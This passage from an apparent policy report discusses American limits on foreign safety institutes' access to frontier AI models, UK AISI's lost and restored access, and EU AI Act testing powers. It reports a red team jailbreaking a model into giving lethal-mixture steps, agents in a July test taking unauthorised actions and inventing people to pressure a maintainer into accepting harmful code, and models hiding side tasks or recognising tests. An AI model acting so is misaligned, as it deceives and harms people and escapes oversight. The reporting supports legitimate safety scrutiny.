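The most important clause would deal with removal from the list. Lutnick could change his annex at any time, so institutes could not rely on it to plan a joint test months ahead. Requiring written reasons and, say, 60 days' notice would let an institute finish work in progress. The department could keep the power to suspend access without notice after a security breach.

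The department could put all this in a letter to each developer, which would be quick but easy to reverse. A published regulation would last longer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could replace private letters with a public control, based on technical thresholds, in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. An exemption for testers would fit into such a rule. An Act of Congress would last longest. The bill on remote access is an obvious place for the exemption, since it would give BIS the power that makes one necessary.

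Allies could also seek guarantees of access through agreements between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, described in University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), recommends this approach and gives Washington a reason to agree. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system partly because the United States might deny others its GPS signal, and unexplained limits on AI could lead allies into similar costly duplication.

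### Objections to an exemption

Washington's main objection would be security. In June, according to Ingham, officials there worried about the risks of letting the technology leave the country. Testers often use models with fewer safeguards than the public versions, so a stolen password at an institute could do more harm than one at an ordinary company. Remote access lets the developer monitor the account and close it, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

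Allies also have a reason to hesitate before asking for an exemption. Under the interpretation that BIS published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, a tester in London needs no American permission to send prompts to a model. A government that asks for an exemption comes close to conceding that permission is required. If the courts later adopted the BIS interpretation, the allies would have helped build a licensing system that the law never required. A British negotiator could limit the damage by stating that the exemption applies only "to the extent that a licence is required", but the political concession would remain.

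A list would also divide the institutes' network. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan would probably qualify. Kenya might not, and neither might the European Union's AI Office, because it is a regulator and Washington has told its own centre to guard against regulators. Members on the list might have to withhold results from the others, and the Network would become harder to run even as some members gained better access. Publishing the security conditions and admitting any institute that met them would address some of RUSI's concerns about tiered access, but the department would still decide which institutes qualified.

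An exemption would remove the legal risk of giving a foreign institute access. It would have solved the British institute's legal problem in June 2026, when the obstacle was a formal order. But it would not oblige developers to grant access, and a company could still refuse, either to protect a trade secret or to please officials who had informally asked it to wait.

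## The September 2026 request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Officials cited no export rule, so an exemption from export licensing would not have protected UK AISI's access. Washington reportedly dropped the request in October. UK AISI has more money and better access to American models than any other foreign institute. If a request alone can shut it out, the others have little reason to think their own access is secure.

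### What the British institute can do

The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million a year. UK AISI lists more than £15 million in research grants. It pays less than private companies do, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

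Xander Davies, an American, leads the British lab's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of the team's tests. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the testers used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers report the problems they find to the companies.

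How much government testers find depends partly on what a company lets them see. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers its systems at several stages of development. It also gave them versions the public never saw, early safeguards and internal security information, and changed its defences in response to their findings. Ordinary customers could find some of the same flaws, but only after release.

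In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. If the 4.7-month estimate is right, an institute that lost access to new models for five months would be describing models about half as capable, by this measure, as the newest ones.

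UK AISI also had a serious failure in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests for which its staff had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged that weak security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. The episode supports the case for testing, but it also gives cautious officials in Washington a reason to ask how safely foreign testers handle these models.

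UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on voluntary agreements. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle of Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that no country except the United States could match this.

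### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. Only American organisations could use the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to admit more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible", as quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

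According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the general public on the same day. From that day the British institute could presumably still test Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but it had lost access to the version with looser safeguards and the chance to report flaws before the launch.

A second opinion would have been valuable because Anthropic found that the new model had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. The model was also among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task without detection. METR, an American evaluation group, did test the model and agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the model automating AI research was low.

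British officials privately feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office criticised nobody in public, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This restraint made sense because the government depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

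On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched that week. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that in June had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

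A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. The official gave two other reasons: the developers were American, and Washington had followed the same policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

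President Trump gave a broader reason. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), he said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Taken literally, his remark would rule out British testing altogether, while the official's explanation would still allow the British to test second.

It is unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Kommersant describes the company's decision as a response to it, but the model had been out for more than three weeks when the request became public. Officials may have made the request well before it was reported, or Anthropic may have guessed what they wanted. The July incident may also have contributed, since Anthropic had just paused some outside cyber tests. That explanation is weaker because the EU's cybersecurity agency, which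 was not involved in the incident, could not get Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic has not explained its decision publicly.

### Was American testing first really the policy?

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. OpenAI rated the model's cyber abilities "critical", so officials are unlikely to have overlooked it as too weak to matter. British testers had also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June.

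The claim could still be true if the policy concerned only the order of testing. Under Trump's June executive order, developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release. Suppose American officials finish with one model in ten days and another in 28. The British would have up to 20 days with the first and two with the second. Two days may be enough for the red team to break a safeguard, but not for a long study of how the model behaves. A rule that American officials test first can therefore shut the British out, even if nobody intends it to.

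This may explain the missing pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, but not why the model stayed closed to the British after its release.

The policy may also have been newer than the official implied. The administration was still settling its review process for closed models on 4 August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A policy that began then would have been less than two months old when the official described it as established practice. Most likely, officials had wanted to see models first since the early summer, acted on this unevenly, and made a clear request only in September. Because the framework is secret, the British could not point to a rule that Washington had broken.

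### Why the companies complied

OpenAI and Anthropic had no legal duty to UK AISI, and turning its testers away broke no publicly known contract. Ignoring the White House, however, could have hurt their businesses. The June order had taken Anthropic's two best models off the market, and the Commerce Secretary had kept the right to reimpose it. In September Anthropic was also asking the government to let more organisations use Mythos 5.1, which gave it another reason to stay on good terms.

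Fear of another order is only part of the explanation. Axios reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic. Both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, and OpenAI agreed to limit the release. A company that sells to its government and hopes for light regulation will often agree to a request without being threatened.

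The legal status of these arrangements was unclear from the start. OpenAI executives said in June that the voluntary framework promised in Trump's executive order did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* concluded that cooperating with the government "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

An informal request also leaves outsiders with nothing to contest. Legion LegalTech was able to sue over the June order within two weeks because the order came in a signed, dated letter that stated a legal basis. In September there was no published document for a court to examine, and UK AISI could not apply for a licence because nobody had told it to obtain one. The informality also made the request easy to drop, since officials did not have to withdraw a rule or admit that one had been wrong.

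### Why Washington changed its mind

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to a summary of that report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on the Telegraph. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Washington has not given a public explanation.

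Lobbying is a plausible cause, although the account crediting a British minister comes from a British newspaper and may rely on British sources. In June, British officials had asked for an exemption for the whole country and had gained little after the first few days. This time they needed much less, only access for one public institute that several American companies already knew and trusted.

The request may also have ended because American agencies had finished testing the September models, which is what the official said they wanted to do. Keeping the models from British testers any longer would then have served no stated purpose.

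*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. It also noted that Trump's new AI task force had told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents. If the administration wants to hear about dangerous behaviour, it has some reason to value a team that is good at finding it.

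The public evidence does not show which of these mattered most. If Narayan's lobbying did, access depends on how well the two governments are getting on. If the American reviews had simply finished, the British may face the same wait with every new model.

### How far access has returned

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until Washington restored access, measuring from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap was at least 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Tests published since then are better evidence than either newspaper report.

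| Model | Public or limited release | British testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Very probably |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By mid-November | Unclear, but the institute tested it in depth by 1 December |

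In September, The Next Web had suggested that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if UK AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. UK AISI apparently did not get Opus 5.5 early, but it seems to have received the next Mythos model in advance. Anthropic announced that model on 9 November, four weeks after the reversal, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the model's system card, the developer's report on its own and outside tests, has a section on testing by UK AISI. Mowshowitz was reviewing the card two days after the launch, so UK AISI had almost certainly worked with the model before it came out. The section is in the part of the card on alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends, so it is weaker evidence that UK AISI also tested the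 model's hacking abilities in advance.

The AI Security Institute had meanwhile kept working on older Anthropic models. On 23 October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which replayed the July scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may partly reflect that suspicion.

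The evidence on OpenAI comes from the institute's report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely watch an attack. This one imitated a well-defended company and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The result probably overstates the danger to a real company somewhat, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, progress had been very fast. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a smaller and weaker network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

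The testers ran both Astra models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so OpenAI must have given them special access. The research group Epoch AI had published its own results on GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November. The British report came two weeks later, so the testers could have run their tests before or after the release.

UK AISI has therefore regained much of its function with the two companies named in the request. Nobody has said publicly whether it again sees models at several stages of development, as it did in 2025, or how many days it gets after the Americans finish.

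### Does the institute have a future?

Keegan McBride, who directs science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks Britain should not count on early access to American models. According to The Next Web, he called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and dismissed any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years. He argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led group of institutes that needs early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

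Trump's complaint about "globalist" organisations fits this argument well, but the tests since October do not, because a government determined to keep foreigners out would be unlikely to have let British testers back in so soon. Still, McBride's two years have barely begun, and the institute's legal position is as weak as it was in August. He makes a good case against relying on early access alone, though he has not shown that the access will end.

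Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. The two institutes' budgets support that comparison, although the White House can also draw on intelligence agencies that know far more about cyberattacks than CAISI does. A better reason to want both teams is that each will miss things. Both governments tested Mythos 5 before its release, but its unauthorised actions did not come to light until July, weeks after the tests.

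The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed the request on Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that a country with less "censorship" might get American software sooner. None of the reasons the official gave concerned speech.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that does not need early access. They suggest it support the British companies that test AI systems for clients, an industry that employs about 12,500 people. The institute's free testing program, Inspect, could become the industry's standard tool. The institute could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it tests AI for a power grid or a hospital, and Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that qualify. Their other suggestions include research on how to verify claims about AI systems, identify AI agents and trace what those agents do.

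Washington could not easily stop any of this, and much of it would be useful. It would keep the institute open and active. It would do less for the institute's original function, because ministers cannot learn what an unreleased model can do from a testing firm's certificate. The institute's reputation also comes largely from its work on the newest models. If it stopped that work, engineers might be less willing to join for a lower salary, and companies might have less reason to adopt its standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff, and accept that the industry role would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. Their plan works best as an addition to early access and would be a poor replacement for it.

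### Compulsory testing and British law

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the affair that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. He wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

A legal duty would have helped in September. Anthropic could have told the White House that British law left it no choice, and officials would have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order that someone could challenge in court. The duty would be much less useful against such an order, because an American company facing contradictory commands from London and Washington would probably obey Washington or stop selling the model in Britain.

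The wording of a law would also matter. Parliament would most naturally regulate models that companies offer to British users. Unless such a law applied to the underlying model in all its forms, it would have covered Fable 5.1 but missed Mythos 5.1, the more dangerous version, which was not offered in Britain. A legal duty might also lead developers to share only what the law requires, whereas Anthropic once voluntarily gave government testers early safeguards and internal security information.

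Britain is not close to passing such a law. After the 2024 election, ministers planned an AI bill that would regulate the largest language models and make the institute an "arm's length" body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. That would have given the institute more independence from ministers, but not necessarily a right to test anything. The bill has not become law. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public.

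When voluntary testing did falter the following month, the government turned to breach reporting. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The amendments concern businesses that AI might harm, and would not require a developer to show the institute a model.

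A different and much more sweeping proposal, a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would forbid anyone in Britain to develop superintelligent AI. Ministers would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and limit them. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel was due to present it on 8 September, according to Jones. Such bills seldom pass without government support, and a ban on development in Britain would have little effect on models that companies build in California.

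A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). He hopes to secure them through a proposed "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so a British right to test American models is unlikely before then.

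## The European Union's legal right to test models

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that allows it to test a developer's model without the developer's consent. The AI Act gives this power to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and a member of the Network, and lets the Commission fine companies that refuse. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In the four months since, the Office has sent formal questions but has apparently not tested a model under the Act. The EU did test Mythos 5, but through negotiation with Anthropic.

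### Information, access and fines

The powers cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, loss of control and biological incidents as examples.

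Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a developer must keep about its model and any other information it needs to check that the developer is complying with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*). The Commission can fine a company just for refusing such a request, wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

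The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what "access" can include, which is more than most companies would offer voluntarily. A developer may have to give testers access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it, and let them inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests,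 so that the questions stay secret.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement guards against bias but may exclude some of the most experienced testers, because AI companies are their main clients.

The European Commission's *Article 101* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, such as a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million.

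The maximum fine lags behind turnover when a company grows quickly, as AI companies often do. If the larger developer's turnover had reached €50 billion by the year of the fine, the €600 million maximum would be 1.2 per cent of it.

Fines will probably also be slow. The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can act faster if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, by ordering the company to keep a model off the European market before proceedings open.

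### Enforcement since August

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not delay or weaken the powers over general-purpose models. The official text shows no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted while the Omnibus was still a proposal that the delay would not directly affect these powers.

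The amendment expanded the Office's responsibilities by making it the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot (European Commission, *Article 75*). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. This extension makes little difference to safety testing because the strongest models are all recent.

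The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk now had to answer additional questions about their extra duties.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. One case was the July attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient and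 sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

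There is no public sign that the Office has evaluated a model under Article 92. In the same newsletter, Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move from information requests to evaluations, and if necessary to fines and removal from the market. The signatories probably knew of no evaluation when they made this request.

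The delay is partly procedural, because the Office can test a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. It can test without this finding when it investigates a systemic risk, and agents that break into other companies' systems seem a good reason to open an investigation. The scientific panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, but it has not announced an alert.

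The Office also has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has some practical experience from helping to run the Network's cybersecurity test in July 2025, but that test used open-weight models and did not require the cooperation of a reluctant developer.

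American pressure may be another reason for caution. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. An evaluation is much milder than a fine, but a company that refused one could be fined. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argues in the same article that the first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years. About four months have passed so far.

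### How the EU gained access to Mythos 5

OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission direct access to its newest model. Anthropic was talking to EU officials at the time but had made no similar offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost this access within days under the American export order.

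The United States lifted that order on 30 June, but the EU did not get the model back straight away. A Commission spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. It did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier, according to The Next Web.

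The June order therefore accounts for less than three weeks of the EU's wait. The other ten weeks came after the legal obstacle was gone, but American influence may explain some of that time too, because Anthropic was still consulting the US government about which foreign partners to admit.

Britain did better with the same models, although its institute has no legal right to any of them.

| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
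|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, released 9 June | Tested before release, and again by 28 July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, released 1 September | No test before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | Tested before release | Access by 10 September |

Access was voluntary in both cases. The Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA. Those powers may still have helped, because a company that expects to be compelled may prefer to offer access first. Virkkunen had warned in June that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, and Anthropic gave ENISA the model 17 days after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic had also been trying to extend access to foreign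 partners since July.

Britain's lead is weak evidence that voluntary access works better in general, because UK AISI has also had more money and an earlier start, and has spent years giving developers useful reports. The fairer conclusion is that the EU's legal right to test models has not yet made up for these advantages.

### Does a statutory mandate protect a safety body?

The legal mandate makes the AI Office hard to abolish or weaken. A cabinet secretary rewrote the American institute's duties with a press statement, but changing the AI Act requires agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. When they reopened the Act in 2026 to make it easier on business, they left the testing powers unchanged.

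Because the EU has a legal right to test models, its access does not depend on a company's goodwill. A developer that dislikes a report by UK AISI can stop sending it models, but the Commission can still demand access to a developer's next model after an unwelcome report by the AI Office. A developer that refuses risks a large fine or the loss of a market of about 450 million people.

A formal demand would also give a company grounds to refuse a request like the one the White House made in September, as a British legal duty would have. RUSI contrasts the published legal basis for the EU's powers with the American government's classified threshold for reviewing models before release. Companies can see what the European law requires of them and can challenge a demand in court.

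These advantages would be greatest before a model's release, but sources disagree on whether the powers apply that early. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Lawyers cited by Constantin say that the Act's research exemption covers testing. They were discussing hacks by agents during companies' own tests, but the same argument would let a developer refuse the Office access to any model it had not yet put on the market. If the lawyers are right, early access is voluntary in Europe, as it is in Britain.

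The exemption is probably harder to use for a model that is already on sale. This could help the Office get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to European customers. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1, so the Office could argue that the two are legally one model and ask for the same access without safeguards that Anthropic's staff have. Nobody is known to have tried this argument, and Anthropic could reply that the Act covers only the version it sells in Europe.

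Companies also have more reason to be wary of the AI Office than of a research institute. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. If a British tester finds that a model's safeguards fail, the developer gets a chance to fix them quietly. The AI Office might treat the same finding as evidence of a breach, and it has five years to fine the company. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the developer to provide only what the law requires. The same could happen under a British testing law.

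The Commission could reduce this problem by separating its testers from the officials who prepare fines, or by promising leniency to companies that report problems themselves. Article 101 is a small step towards such leniency, since it requires the Commission to take a developer's formal commitments into account when it sets a fine.

RUSI's other objection is that the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, asks developers to give independent evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. The July regulation has since resolved most of this objection for the Office itself, because each of its demands must now name the components, technical means and deadline. Private evaluators working under the code still have no definition of the access they should get.

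A developer can also avoid the powers for a time by releasing a model in Europe later than elsewhere. It loses sales and may lose customers to competitors, but the loss is small for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only a few dozen or a few hundred organisations would use anyway. Companies often release their most dangerous models most narrowly, so the threat of losing the European market may be weakest for the models that most need testing.

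### When American and European law conflict

European law cannot require the US government to grant an export licence. For example, the Commission could give the developer with a €20 billion turnover 30 days to open a model to European testers, and on the tenth day the US Commerce Department could tell the company that it needs a licence before it lets any foreigner use the model.

The developer would probably apply for the licence and ask the Commission for more time, which the July regulation allows if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline. It could meanwhile answer written questions, although detailed technical documents might need a licence too. If Washington then refused the licence, the developer would have to break one of the two laws, risking criminal prosecution in the United States if it opened the model or a European fine of up to €600 million if it did not.

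Article 101 makes no exception for companies that refuse because of a foreign law. The developer could hardly claim that its refusal was unintentional, so its better argument would be over the size of the fine. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice could cancel it. The developer would almost certainly obey the US government, as it would in a conflict with British law, and challenge the fine in court.

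The Commission could also order the model off the European market, but the effect would depend on the American restriction. In June, Anthropic had already switched off both models for everyone, so the Commission would have had nothing to remove. The September request affected only testers, and the companies kept selling most of their new models abroad. Under that kind of restriction, an order would put pressure on the company, because it would lose sales that the US government had been willing to allow. The testers still would not get the model unless the company or the US government gave way.

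The Commission can reduce the risk of a conflict with American export rules by asking for remote access, which those rules are least likely to cover, and by demanding weights or source code only when a test needs them. Sending inspectors to California to read controlled source code would still be a deemed export.

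## International agreements and scientific reports of 2026

In 2026 two groups of scientists reported on AI to the world's governments, and national leaders signed one agreement on frontier models and proposed three more. American export controls can do little to stop this work, because nobody needs an export licence to summarise published research or sign a declaration. But the reports and agreements help safety institutes last only if they give the institutes something they lack, such as money, access to models or a binding mandate.

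### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023, according to Knott's university slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It includes no model testing of its own and makes no policy recommendations.

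The report's first edition, in January 2025, got little attention from politicians. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the organisers of that February's summit relegated discussion of the report to a back room. Knott points out that the summit's declaration did not mention the report.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. This did the report little practical harm, because it draws on published papers that are available without American support, and because backing it commits a government to very little.

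### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate.

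Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel reports to the Dialogue every year but cannot inspect companies or demand their documents. Before the first Dialogue, in July, Chatham House urged the UN to use the new scientific report on its agenda to give policymakers a shared picture of AI's risks and capabilities. It also warned that effective global rules were a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies.

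Other governments want such a forum. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica.

One of the panel's shorter briefs, from November, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, since models perform far worse in many of them and can be less safe. The Network found the same weakness in its February 2025 language exercise. A government needs native speakers for such tests, but it can run them on an open-weight model or through an ordinary customer account.

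### Assessing models that the panel cannot test

Scientific panels on other subjects also rely on other people's measurements. The UN's climate panel does no original research, but thousands of scientists at independent institutions study the same atmosphere and can check one another's results. By contrast, only a few organisations have examined a frontier model with its safeguards off, and in most cases the developer chose them.

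In mid-September 2026, a panel relying on published evidence would have had to assess the dangers of Mythos 5.1 mainly from Anthropic's own report and the views of METR, the American evaluation group. UK AISI and the EU's cybersecurity agency had no access to the model, and CAISI was under orders to pause its public reviews. The panel could still have judged whether Anthropic's tests were well designed, but it would have had little chance of discovering a danger that both Anthropic and METR had missed.

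American restrictions therefore affect the panel indirectly. Its members can keep working without a licence, but they have less independent evidence to work with.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February, AI's hacking abilities grow almost sixfold in a year. The panel's briefs can partly make up for this.

Giving the panel its own access to unreleased models would be difficult. Its members include both Americans and Chinese, so the US government would be very unlikely to trust it with a model that US officials consider a weapon. The panel could more realistically record, for each leading model, who outside the company has tested it, how early and with what access. Governments could then see which safety claims no outsider has checked.

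### The G7's "trusted partners"

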